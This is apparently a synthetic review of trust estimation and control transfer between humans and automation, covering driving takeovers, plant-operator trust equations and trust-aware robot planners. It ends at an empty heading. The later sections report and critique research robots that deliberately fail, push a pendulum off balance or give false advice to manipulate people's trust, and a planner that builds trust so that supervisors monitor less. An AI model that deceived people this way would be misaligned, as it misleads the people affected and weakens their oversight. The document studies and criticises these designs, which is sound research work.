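# Trust Estimation and the Transfer of Control Between Automated Agents and Humans

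## Trust, readiness and the decision to hand over control

In systems that people and machines run together, trust estimation means quantifying how far one party trusts the other or can rely on it. Designers need these estimates when a person and a machine can both do a task and someone or something must decide which of them does it. A car that steers itself on the motorway must eventually return control to its driver. A software assistant with access to somebody's calendar must decide which meetings it may move on its own and which it must ask about. A control transfer is a change, in either direction, in who decides or acts. Researchers have studied these transfers for decades in process plants, aircraft and cars. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) propose applying the resulting rules to today's AI agents, which face the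 same choice between acting, asking, waiting and giving up control.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude that an agent, which may be a machine or another person, will help them reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This definition comes from *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See's review of research on why people use automation badly. Reliance is the act of leaving all or part of a task to the machine.

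Trust in automation and reliance on it often differ. In the scheme that Lee and See adopt from social psychology, beliefs about a machine shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour such as reliance only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on workload and on operators' confidence in their own skill, which experimenters measured alongside trust when they had plant operators choose between manual and automatic control. Because reliance has several causes, it is hard for a machine to infer its user's trust from the reliance it observes. For example, a driver who keeps both hands on the wheel may distrust the car or may simply like driving.

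Calibration is the match between trust and the real ability of the party trusted. Overtrust is trust that exceeds that ability, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. Their examples of overtrust include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their examples of undertrust include paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Trust can also be too general, lacking what Lee and See call specificity. For example, someone may rightly trust a car to stay in its lane but wrongly extend that trust to braking for a stopped lorry.

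### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

The human and the automated agent each estimate how far to trust the other, and either estimate may differ from the other's actual ability. The table separates five quantities, using the example of a car approaching roadworks.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| The person's trust in the machine | The person's attitude | The driver expects the car to cope with the roadworks |
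| Trust estimate | The value the machine infers for that attitude | The software infers high trust because the driver seldom checks the road |
| Readiness | The person's actual ability to take control successfully at this moment | The driver is reading a message and has not seen the cones |
| The machine's trust in the human | The machine's estimate of whether this person can be relied on for this task now | The camera finds a face pointing forward, and the software rates the driver as available |
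| The machine's confidence in itself | The machine's estimate of its own chance of success | The software puts its chance of getting through at 90% |

The car in the table mistakenly rates an unavailable driver as available. The fourth row applies the human term "trust" to a number in software. Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues (2024) call this artificial trust in *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork* and describe how a machine might form it. The machine observes outward cues, such as past performance on the task, and infers inner qualities from them, forming one belief about the person's competence and another about their willingness. Like a person, it can overtrust or undertrust. Centeio Jorge and colleagues found little research on machines' trust in people. Several computational methods for inferring qualities from cues existed, but nobody had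 yet successfully tested one in live interaction as a way of estimating people's trustworthiness.

Readiness is narrower than general competence. A superb driver who is reaching for a phone under the seat is, for the next few seconds, not ready to take over. High trust does not imply high readiness either, and may well imply the reverse, since people who trust a machine have less reason to watch it. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) reports an experiment in which drivers braked later in a takeover scenario after using perfectly reliable automation than after using automation that worked half the time, possibly because they assumed the car would deal with the hazard. A machine that treated their trust as a sign of readiness would have rated the slower drivers as more ready.

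### Switched and blended control

Control can change hands in two ways. In switched control one party at a time is in charge, as when a driver turns cruise control on and off. In blended control both act at once and the system combines their inputs, each with a weight. If the driver's command is uH and the machine's is uA, the vehicle receives

wH × uH + wA × uA

and switched control is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the other 0. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, draw the same picture with switches and weights, and give steering and speed a separate set each. A driver can therefore share the steering with the car while the car alone controls the speed.

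In one practical form of blending, a motor applies guiding forces to the steering wheel that the driver can feel and resist. De Winter and colleagues debate its merits among themselves in their article. Abbink argues that blending keeps the driver engaged and so able to catch the machine's errors, while the opposing side argues that switching has more potential to improve road safety. They agree that switched control does better in simple environments and blended control in moderately complex ones.

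Whether the person, the machine or either may start a transfer is a separate design choice. Lu and colleagues sort transfers by who starts them, who ends up in control, and whether the change is optional or required. A party that starts a transfer to take control is usually ready for it. When a party starts a transfer to hand control to the other, the other may not be ready, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the initiating party must first make sure the other is able to drive. Takeover requests, a machine's signals that the person must take control, are of this riskier kind. A careful design therefore includes a fallback for when nobody responds, such as having the machine stop the car.

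The driving automation scale that the car industry cites most, from the engineering association SAE International (2021), has six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At level 2 (partial automation), the driver must supervise at all times, while at level 3 (conditional automation), the driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request.

### The decision rule

Suppose the machine would succeed at the task with probability rA and the person with probability rH. A failure costs C, whoever causes it. The transfer itself costs k, which covers the interruption, the lost seconds and any confusion. If the machine keeps control, the expected cost is (1 − rA) × C. If it hands over, the expected cost is (1 − rH) × C + k. Handing over is cheaper, and control should pass to the person, when

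(rH − rA) × C > k.

The same rule applies to transfers from the person to the machine, with the two probabilities swapped. When neither party is enough better than the other to outweigh the drawbacks of a transfer, control should stay where it is.

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) derived an early rule of this kind for choosing whether a human or a machine should detect faults. It uses each party's rates of misses and false alarms, the benefits of right decisions and losses from wrong ones, and how often faults occur. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe systems with cruder triggers, which hand over whenever the machine is uncertain or whenever its error could do serious harm. These triggers don't consider how well the person would perform. A machine's uncertainty is a poor reason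 to hand over to someone who would do worse, even when the stakes are high, because a larger C makes k less important but doesn't make the person a better driver than the machine.

If rA is 0.90 and rH is estimated at 0.97, then, ignoring k, handing over seems to cut the risk of failure from 10% to 3%. But if the driver is distracted and the true rH is 0.70, the overestimate of readiness leads to a transfer that raises the risk to 30%, three times the risk of leaving the machine in control.

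Whether the machine should hand over every time depends on how often drivers are distracted. If they are distracted in one case out of five, handing over every time gives an average risk of 8.4%, slightly better than the 10% risk if the machine keeps control. Once distraction is more common than about one case in four, handing over every time is worse than never handing over. A machine that could distinguish perfectly between attentive and distracted drivers, and handed over only to the attentive ones, would reduce the average risk to 4.4% in the one-in-five case. Driver monitoring systems are meant to supply that information. They use sensors and software to estimate attention, usually from gaze, head position or steering input. The Fords that crashed in 2024 with the BlueCruise driver-assistance system running had one.

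Handing control to a distracted driver can still be the right choice. If the machine's own chance of success has dropped to 0.50, for example because a sensor has failed, a driver at 0.70 is the better option of the two, and a safe stop may be better than both. The machine's estimate of its own chance can also be wrong, with the same consequences as a wrong rH.

The person's trust in the machine has an indirect effect, since it is not a term in the formula. It influences how closely they have been watching, and therefore rH, and whether they accept a transfer or override it. A trust estimate can therefore help a machine predict what its user will do, but it is unsafe to use as a substitute for readiness.

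### Two kinds of error

A rule that relies on estimates can transfer control when it should not, as with the distracted driver, or fail to transfer it when it should. For example, if the machine estimated an attentive driver's rH at 0.85 when the true value was 0.97, it would keep control and leave the risk at 10% instead of reducing it to 3%. In these examples, the mistaken transfer adds 20 percentage points of risk and the missed transfer forgoes a reduction of 7, but in other cases the missed transfer could be the worse error.

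Electric Elves, an office system built by Scerri and colleagues, made both errors. It gave each member of a research group a software assistant that rescheduled meetings and volunteered its user for presentations. An early version learned from users' answers when to decide alone and when to ask. If a user didn't reply, the assistant waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the limit had returned the decision to the assistant, which was less able than the user to make it. Another generalised too far from a few examples and cancelled its user's meeting with the division director, a decision it should have left to the user.

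Scerri and colleagues solved this by planning a sequence of transfers in advance. In their notation, H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides itself. The agent can also extend the time available, for instance by postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. To compare sequences, they take the expected quality of a decision made at time t, subtract the harm caused by waiting until t, and average the result over the times at which an answer might arrive. Unlike the simple rule, this calculation accounts for the chance that the human never answers.

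The same errors arise when a machine takes control away from a person. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, analyse a car whose driver has not braked although the vehicle ahead is slowing sharply. A warning prevents the accident only if the computer interprets the traffic correctly, the computer detects that the driver is not braking, and the driver then reacts in time. Automatic braking needs only the first two conditions. If the three conditions are met with invented probabilities of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.80, the warning works about 74% of the time and automatic braking about 93%. But if the computer mistakes a safe road for a dangerous one, a needless warning annoys the driver, whereas needless emergency braking risks a collision from behind. Waiting for better evidence makes such false alarms rarer but leaves the driver less time to act on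 a warning.

### Why people who only monitor lose readiness

So far rH has been a fixed property of the person, but it also depends on what the machine leaves the person to do. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) showed this for industrial plants. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes an irony in this sense as a solution that makes a problem bigger. Engineers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, and then ask the same operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

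Bainbridge gives three reasons why human takeovers go badly. First, manual skill fades without use, particularly the sense of when and how strongly to act, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect and make the process oscillate around its target. Second, the operator doesn't know the current state of the process. People who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator called in by an alarm has no time to do this. Third, vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. The operator also takes over when something is already wrong, so the task demands more skill than usual.

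The evidence that people lose skill when automation takes over is weaker than the fame of the argument suggests. De Winter and colleagues found few experiments and mostly correlations. Long-haul pilots, for example, fly less well by hand than short-haul pilots, who land more often but also fly different aircraft. In an older laboratory study, people who returned to a tracking task after one or two years started out worse but recovered within about 15 minutes. That is fast enough for a plant with time to spare, but not for a driver, who is typically assumed to have 10 to 30 seconds to take over in discussions of higher automation. There is better evidence that people lose attention, though this is not inevitable. In some studies, drivers with a reason to stay alert noticed more of the road when the car steered.

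In the decision rule, a rise in rA can therefore lower rH, because with a better machine the person acts less often and is less ready when needed. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may require the most investment in training. A similar problem arises with software agents. Mirsky and colleagues note that handing a decision to a person achieves little if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown for processes that can be stopped easily and with little loss. For processes that fail within seconds, too fast for a person to respond, Bainbridge held that engineers must provide a reliable automatic response, and that if they cannot, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

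## Plant operators choosing between manual and automatic control

Much of what researchers know about how trust in a machine rises and falls comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant. In an experiment Lee and Moray published in 1992, people ran such a plant on a computer and could choose between automatic and manual control, with the operator making every transfer. Lee and Moray's equations only predict what the operator will do, whereas later machines, such as a robot arm that infers how much its partner trusts it, act on their own predictions.

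### The plant and its faults

Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt a version of Muir and Moray's milk pasteurisation plant. Raw milk flows from a main vat through a heater to a valve. Milk between 70 and 85°C goes on to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, while cooler milk returns to the main vat. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without emptying the main vat, which would crash the plant. The operator always sets the heating manually, but can either type in a flow rate for the pump or leave it to an automatic controller, which matches the pump to the incoming milk.

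The faults in Lee and Moray's study made a control deliver more or less than its setting. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) lists four sizes of fault, averaging 15, 20, 30 and 35%. With a 30% fault, a control set to 14 would deliver about 10 or 18. The operators were inexperienced and rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 10.

Muir and Moray varied the pump's behaviour and its display separately. In Jieun Lee's version, the pump ran exactly at the set rate, ran 10% too fast, or varied randomly around that rate. The display was either accurate or wrong in one of the same two ways, giving nine combinations. After each run, the operators marked a 100 mm line to show how much they trusted the pump.

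In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) found that operators used automation they trusted and used manual control when they distrusted it. Operators also monitored trusted automation less, which leaves people unready when it fails. Any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered their trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components.

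The replication only weakly supports the link between trust and use. Jieun Lee tested twelve students and analysed nine, because three had let the vat run empty. Trust correlated with time in automatic mode at 0.31, accounting for about a tenth of the variation. Three of the nine always ran the pump by hand and three always left it in automatic, so most of them did not switch modes as their trust rose and fell. A random display error lowered average trust from 83 to 75, but errors in the pump's behaviour had no significant overall effect. Nine people are too few to overturn the original result. These students also used the automatic pump far more than Muir and Moray's operators had, which Jieun Lee attributes to the spread of automation since the 1980s.

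### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to their operators' ratings with time series analysis, a family of statistical methods for quantities that depend on their own past. Present trust is a share of previous trust, plus an amount for good performance, minus an amount for a fault, with corrections for the performance and fault of the trial before. As Raeth and Reising restate it,

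T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1)

T(t) is trust in trial t. P is the combined performance of operator and automation, as a percentage of the best possible. F is the size of the fault, from 1 for the smallest to 4 for the largest, or 0 for none. The equation carries forward 57% of the previous trial's trust, and with it 57% of any drop caused by a fault in that trial. The last term adds to trust after such a fault to offset about 70% of the carried-over drop. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding trials further back did not improve the fit.

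Suppose the plant has been running without faults at 80% performance, at which the equation settles at a trust of 9.11. Then a 30% fault (F = 3) strikes and performance drops to 60%. Trust becomes

0.570 × 9.11 + 0.062 × 60 − 0.013 × 80 − 0.740 × 3 = 5.65

In the next trial, the fault is gone and performance is back at 80%. Trust jumps to 8.3, then rises to 8.6 and 8.8, closing 43% of the remaining gap each time.

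If the fault persists but the operator learns to work around it and performance returns to 80%, trust recovers only to about 6. This fits the original finding, as Jieun Lee reports it, that trust was lowest when a fault first occurred and partly recovered while the fault continued.

The equation's output is not capped, so at 100% performance it settles at 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10. The equation is also hard to apply in other settings. Raeth and Reising wanted an aircraft to predict how much work a fighter pilot would leave to the automation, which required faults larger than 35%. They added a fifth fault code for total failure and a term for danger, but concede that no experimental data support the extended fault scale. John Lee advised them to set the fifth code at 45%, closer to the original data, but they kept it at 100%. They tested the extended equation on simulated missions, not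 on pilots.

### Trust minus self-confidence

An operator who thinks poorly of the automatic controller may think even less of their own manual control. Lee and Moray therefore suggested in 1992 that the choice depends on both trust and self-confidence, the operator's belief in their own ability to run the plant by hand. In their 1994 study, use of the automatic controller followed the difference between the two. As Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, summarise it, use also depended on how much the operator had used automatic control before and on a personal bias. Schematically,

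U(t) = a × U(t−1) + b × [T(t) − S(t)] + bias

where U is the use of automatic control, S is self-confidence, and a and b are weights fitted to the data. The first term expresses reluctance to change mode: whatever the operator did last, they tend to do again.

John Lee's (1992) doctoral thesis behind these experiments, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that a model of this type accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. The personal biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation. These figures are high for human behaviour, but they are not due to trust and self-confidence alone, because people who seldom change mode are easy to predict from their last choice and their personal bias.

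Gao and Lee represent operators' reluctance to switch modes as a threshold, θ. An operator in automatic mode switches to manual only when trust minus self-confidence falls below −θ, and an operator in manual mode switches back only when that difference rises above +θ.

They compared this model with data from 24 people who had run a simulated orange juice pasteuriser for 38 four-minute trials over three days. Every trial began in automatic mode, and the operators could change mode at any time. After some trials without faults, the operators went through runs of ten trials in which either automatic or manual control had faults that grew steadily larger. Half of the operators heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant, and the other half heard meaningless noise.

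Within a trial, operators spent nearly all their time in a single mode, either manual or automatic. The model's threshold reproduces this behavior. When Gao and Lee set it to zero, their simulated operators changed mode constantly, and the model explained only 6% of the variance in one of the four conditions. When they set it very high, the simulated operators never left the mode they first chose, and the figure was 4%. With an intermediate value, the model explained between 74% and 79% of the variance in each condition. They chose that value partly by searching for a good fit to the same data, so these figures don't measure how well the model would predict the behavior of new operators.

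The threshold model closely resembles the decision rule (rH − rA) × C > k, with the operator's feelings in place of the true probabilities. Trust replaces the machine's chance of success, self-confidence replaces the person's, and θ replaces k/C, the loss from a transfer relative to the loss from failure. Under the rule, a smaller difference between the chances of success justifies a transfer when the loss from failure is greater. But people may require a larger difference. Gao and Lee associate important or risky decisions with a higher threshold, because people deliberate longer before they commit themselves.

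We can illustrate the threshold's effect with the trust values from the run above, an invented operator self-confidence of 7.5, and a threshold of 1.

| Trial | Fault | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Mode chosen for the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 9.1 | +1.6 | Automatic |
| 1 | 30% | 5.7 | −1.8 | Manual |
| 2 | None | 8.3 | +0.8 | Manual |
| 3 | None | 8.6 | +1.1 | Automatic |

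Without a threshold, the operator would return to automatic control after trial 2. With a threshold of 1.5, they would stay in manual control until after trial 6, although the fault lasted only one trial.

### When self-confidence is wrong

The operator in the table would make the same choices whether or not their self-confidence was justified. Suppose their real skill is a 4 and their trust of 5.7 during the fault is accurate. The faulty automatic controller is then still better than the operator, yet the operator takes over and runs the plant by hand for two trials. Now suppose another operator has the same accurate trust and a real skill of 7.5, but a self-confidence of only 4. Their trust exceeds their self-confidence by 1.7, so they leave the faulty controller running when they should take over. Better calibration of trust would not prevent either mistake, because both operators' trust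 is already accurate. Trust alone also can't predict what the two operators will do, since they trust the controller equally and make opposite choices.

Underconfidence may well last longer than overconfidence because, as Gao and Lee point out, operators can observe their own manual performance only while they are in manual control. Overconfident operators take over and see how well they do, whereas underconfident operators leave the automation on and get no such feedback. In the simulations, a strong initial bias towards automation, modelled as a low opinion of one's manual ability, changed behaviour a great deal. An equally strong bias towards manual control had little effect. Every trial began in automatic mode, so the simulated operators kept seeing how good the automation was and soon corrected a low opinion of it.

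### Different reactions to success and failure

In Lee and Moray's equation, a gain in performance raises trust exactly as much as an equal loss lowers it. People may not respond so evenly, and researchers often describe trust as quicker to lose than to gain. The model in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) allows responses to gains and losses to differ.

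In one experiment, 51 people supervised a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 km across. Each supervisor used a slider to set how far the robots spread out. A wide formation covered ground faster, but a narrow one detected survivors more reliably. The supervisors were also given subtraction problems to keep them busy. Before each session they answered a 14-question survey, which gave a starting value for their trust. During the session they reported each rise or fall in trust, and each report moved the value by 5 percentage points. If 45 seconds passed without a report, the simulation paused until they gave one.

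The model updates trust in small steps:

T(k+1) = A × T(k) + B × P(k) + G

P is the recent rate of finding survivors minus the average rate so far, so it measures performance against what the supervisor has come to expect. A, B and G take one set of values when P is negative and another when it is zero or positive. Other sets apply at the ends of the scale to keep trust between 0 and 100%, which Lee and Moray's equation did not do. The model also allows for intermittent communication, in which the robots send an update only when their progress has changed noticeably and the system registers a new slider setting only when it differs enough from the last one.

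Williams and colleagues fitted the model to each person's first session and sorted people into three groups by how strongly their trust carried over from one step to the next. They call the largest group, 59.2% of participants, ambivalent. In this group trust carried over about equally after good and bad performance, but a shortfall lowered trust nearly three times as much as an equal surplus raised it (B was 24.2 for shortfalls and 8.88 for surpluses). Another 32.6% were pessimistic, meaning quick to lose trust and slow to gain it. The remaining 8%, about four people, were optimistic and showed the reverse pattern.

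The pessimists' B is negative in both states, so the more the robots exceed expectations, the less trust the model predicts at the next step. Williams and colleagues do not explain this puzzling result. The model may have captured a drift in these people's ratings over the session rather than a reaction to the robots.

Williams and colleagues tested the models by predicting each person's trust during their second session. A single model for everyone had the largest worst-case error. The group models did better, and those for the pessimists and optimists also did better than models fitted to each individual, probably because the individual models reflected quirks of the first session that did not recur. But the comparison may favor the small groups, because it uses the largest error among the people each model covers, and the largest of four errors tends to be smaller than the largest of 51,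 whichever model is better.

The groups could be useful in practice because a machine might place a new user in one after a few reports and then estimate trust without asking again. Williams and colleagues have not tested this. They assigned people to groups only after fitting a model to a full session of each person's reports, and they leave to future work a system that estimates trust as it runs and adjusts the robots' behaviour accordingly. Their supervisors could change only the spread of the formation, so they never took over from the robots. The model has no term for self-confidence, so even a perfect estimate of trust from it would not be enough to predict whether a plant operator was about to switch to manual control.

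## A robot arm that infers how far its partner trusts it

A robot arm and a person clear a table of three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The arm reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or moves the object by hand. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues report in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) that inexperienced partners stopped the arm as it reached for the glass, although it could handle everything on the table. The researchers therefore gave the arm a planner that predicts such interventions and uses the predictions to choose its next object.

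The team scores points for each object:

| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm clears it | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The arm drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| The person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The human partner can always step in safely, but doing so earns no reward. A planner that ignores trust has the robot start with the glass because it is worth the most. The robot therefore handles the most fragile object when its partner has the least reason to trust it.

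### Planning with trust as a hidden state

Chen and colleagues describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A Markov decision process divides a task into steps. At each step the world is in some state and the robot picks an action. The action earns a reward and leads to a new state with known probabilities. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In a partially observable process, the robot cannot see part of the state, so it uses related signals to calculate a probability for each value the hidden part could have. This set of probabilities is called a belief. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief, and solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

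The visible part of the state is which objects remain on the table, the hidden part is the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7, and the signal is whether the person steps in. The robot's belief is therefore an estimate of the person's trust. An action can be useful because it earns points immediately, changes the person's trust, or reveals it.

The planner needs two models of the person. Chen and colleagues fitted both to data from 222 people online, who watched videos of the arm and rated their trust after every move. One model describes how trust changes:

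new trust = a × old trust + b + random variation

Each kind of event, such as the arm lifting a bottle or dropping the can, has its own values of a and b. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, most steeply when trust was high. When people stepped in, their trust stayed the same or fell slightly.

The other model links trust to intervention. Trust sets the chance of success, p, that the person expects for this object. The person then lets the arm carry on with probability

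1 / (1 + e^(−V)), where V = p × (points for success) + (1 − p) × (points for failure)

For the glass, V is 12p − 9, so a partner who gives the arm a 75% chance of success is as likely to step in as not. At 90%, the partner lets it carry on 86% of the time, and at 60%, only 14%. For a bottle, V never falls below zero, so even a very distrustful partner lets the arm try at least half the time. This makes bottles good objects to start with when building trust.

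The data only weakly support the link between trust and intervention. A model without trust fitted the data almost as well (log-likelihood of −156.4, versus −153.4 with trust), and the trust model has more parameters.

### One step of inference

Suppose that trust can only be high or low and that the robot starts at 50% for each. People with high trust step in 10% of the time and people with low trust 60% of the time. The arm reaches for an object and nobody steps in, which happens 90% of the time under high trust and 40% under low trust. By Bayes' rule, the probability of high trust is now

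(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.45 / 0.65 = 0.69

If the person had stepped in, the estimate would have fallen to 14%. Intervening is much stronger evidence than not intervening, because people who trust the robot rarely intervene.

The invented rates are close to measured ones. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, fitted a two-level trust model to data from 33 people who supervised a simulated robot collecting groceries. In the fitted model, people intervene on difficult items 6% of the time when trust is high and 57% of the time when it is low. Chen's planner makes the same calculation over seven levels of trust, then adjusts the result for the effect of the arm's latest success or failure on trust.

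### Bottles first

The arm never dropped anything in either of Chen and colleagues' experiments. The baseline planner, whose model of the person left out trust, took the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-aware planner took the bottles first and the glass last. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire, but the robot did not use their answers.

In an online experiment, 101 people worked with the trust-aware planner and 100 with the baseline, all through recorded videos. The trust-aware teams scored significantly higher (p = 0.006) because people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In the laboratory, 20 people worked with a real arm, ten per planner. Nobody in the trust-aware group stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass than in the baseline group. The trust-aware teams again scored significantly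 higher (p = 0.004).

These results show that the order of the objects matters, but they are weaker evidence that the robot needs to estimate trust. A robot with a fixed rule to take the safest objects first might have done as well, and neither experiment included one. Average trust also did not differ significantly between the groups. Chen and colleagues say this is partly because, although people intervened more often when the baseline arm went for the glass, its early success impressed them more when they let it try.

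### Why the most trusted robot scored worse

More trust helped these teams because the arm was perfectly reliable and its partners trusted it too little. Chen and colleagues then simulated an arm that drops the glass nine times out of ten. Letting this arm try yields an expected 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, while stepping in yields 0, so high trust in it is overtrust and lowers the team's expected score.

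The researchers also allowed the simulated arm to fail on purpose and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The best policy they found starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, trust is probably low already, so the arm can go for the glass without staging failures first. If the person lets it carry on, trust is probably high, so the arm deliberately fails with the bottles to make the person more likely to step in when it reaches for the glass. Failing with three bottles forfeits 0.9 points, while each glass left to the arm loses 7.8, so the failures are worthwhile if they make an intervention at least 12 percentage points more likely. With the original bottle reward, the increase would have to be 38 percentage points, which may be why the researchers lowered the reward.

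For comparison, a second policy maximised trust instead of points. Under this policy, the arm starts with the glass because a new partner is likely to step in before it can fail, and because an early failure reduces trust less than a late one. Over 10,000 simulated runs, it averaged −1.65 points, while the policy that maximised points averaged −1.36. The simulated partners came from the fitted models, so these runs don't show that real people respond to staged failures in this way.

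### When the person is not looking

A person may not step in because they are reading a message, but the robot in the worked example would still count this as a sign of trust. After five uninterrupted moves, its estimate would be 98%, even if its partner had left the room. Mangalindan and colleagues excluded six of their original 39 participants for behaviour that included inattention and constantly checking their phones. Excluding them makes the estimates cleaner, but it also removes the people whose trust such a robot is most likely to estimate wrongly.

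People also tend to watch a robot less when they trust it more. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people chose in each round between monitoring a robot and labelling images for extra points. They monitored the robot an estimated 72% of the time at the lowest of four trust levels and 23% at the highest. Suppose we add these rates to the worked example and apply its 10% and 60% interruption rates only to people who are watching. An uninterrupted move then raises the probability of high trust from 50% to 63%, but lowers the probability that the person is watching from 48% to 32%. A robot that used its trust estimate to measure readiness would therefore raise its estimate of readiness when it should lower it.

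The arm that drops nine glasses out of ten relies on its partner to step in, and a partner who isn't looking will neither notice its deliberate failures nor save the glass. The partner's attention hardly matters if a robot never fails. Zahedi and colleagues warn that their own planner, which builds trust so that the supervisor will monitor less, assumes that the robot's model of the task is correct. If that model might be wrong, they suggest heavily penalizing unobserved failures so that the robot does not build more trust than it deserves.

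### A robot that upsets a pendulum

In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) designed a robot that uses trust to hand over work. They define a trusting person as someone who takes a robot's actions as a sign of what it is trying to achieve and does not suspect that the actions are meant to influence them. The designers assume this trust rather than having the robot estimate it from the person's behaviour.

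Ten volunteers used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum on a moving cart, together with a virtual robot. Both were supposed to keep the pendulum upright, but the robot also earned a reward when the person did the work. In five trials the robot helped at every step. In another five it began by pushing the pendulum off balance. In those trials people controlled the cart for significantly more of the time, but the pendulum spent less time upright. People also mistakenly came to doubt that the robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright, and their agreement with that statement fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. They felt they understood the robot about as well as before (5.45 and 5.05, not a significant difference).

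Losey and Sadigh used a simulation, rather than the volunteers, to test what happens when the robot's model of the person is wrong. A robot and a simulated person push a table towards a goal, and each would rather save effort. The robot first pulls the table the wrong way, which suggests that it cares little about the goal, so the person takes over more of the pushing. This trick left both better off when the person learned from the robot's actions in the way the robot assumed. But with simulated people who never learned, or who expected the robot to keep doing what it was doing, the trick could leave the robot worse off than two simpler strategies that only pushed towards the goal.

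The robot coped better with such errors when it assumed that people learn fast. A robot that expects a fast learner tries less hard to influence the person. It pulls the table back only a little, so it wastes little effort even if the person learns nothing. Losey and Sadigh therefore recommend that a robot unsure about the person's trust start by assuming a high learning rate.

### The charge of manipulation

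A robot that fails on purpose or upsets a pendulum does so to change what a person believes, without the person knowing. This could reasonably be called manipulation. Losey and Sadigh defend it by arguing that too much help is a common problem in rehabilitation, where patients need to make the effort themselves. But a physiotherapist who holds back for this reason can explain why, and the patient can object. The volunteers with the pendulum could not object because they did not realise they had misunderstood the robot.

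The method also does not ensure that the person benefits. In a worked example by Losey and Sadigh, a robot and a person set a table, and each wants many plates on it but would prefer the other to carry them. The robot brings one plate when it could bring two, and a trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and fetches the rest. The robot's reward rises from 2.4 to 2.8, while the person's falls from 4 to 2. In the table-pushing simulation, by contrast, the person gained from being misled. The difference comes from the tasks, because the robot's objective gives no weight to whether the person's beliefs are true.

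A seemingly harmless assumption about human behaviour can also lead a robot to manipulate people. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scouts buildings and advises a person whether to put on protective gear. In one version, a person who distrusts the robot ignores its advice. In the other, the person does the opposite. With trust at 20%, the robot can best get the second person to wear the gear by advising against it, since the person will then put it on 80% of the time. The simulated robot did learn to give such advice. If the person would actually just ignore advice they distrust, the false recommendation gains nothing and endangers them whenever they follow it. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues add a bonus for each gain in trust, large at first and smaller later. In their simulations, the bonus helped to establish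 trust with little loss in mission performance.

The objection is stronger against some designs than others. Taking the bottles first gives people true evidence of what the arm can do, though it would mislead them if the arm were good with bottles and bad with glass. The staged failures give people a more accurate belief about how well the arm handles glass, but they do so through deception. Chen and colleagues justify them by pointing out that the arm cannot talk, but a warning light would convey the same fact without deceiving anyone. The pendulum robot is the hardest to defend because it left people with a false belief about its goal.

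*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which a standard method for influencing people became less effective as they learned to anticipate the robot. Robots that were deliberately harder to anticipate kept their influence for longer. But Chen and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire whose first question is how far people can predict the robot's behaviour, so a designer who preserves influence this way may lose trust.

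### Asking for help

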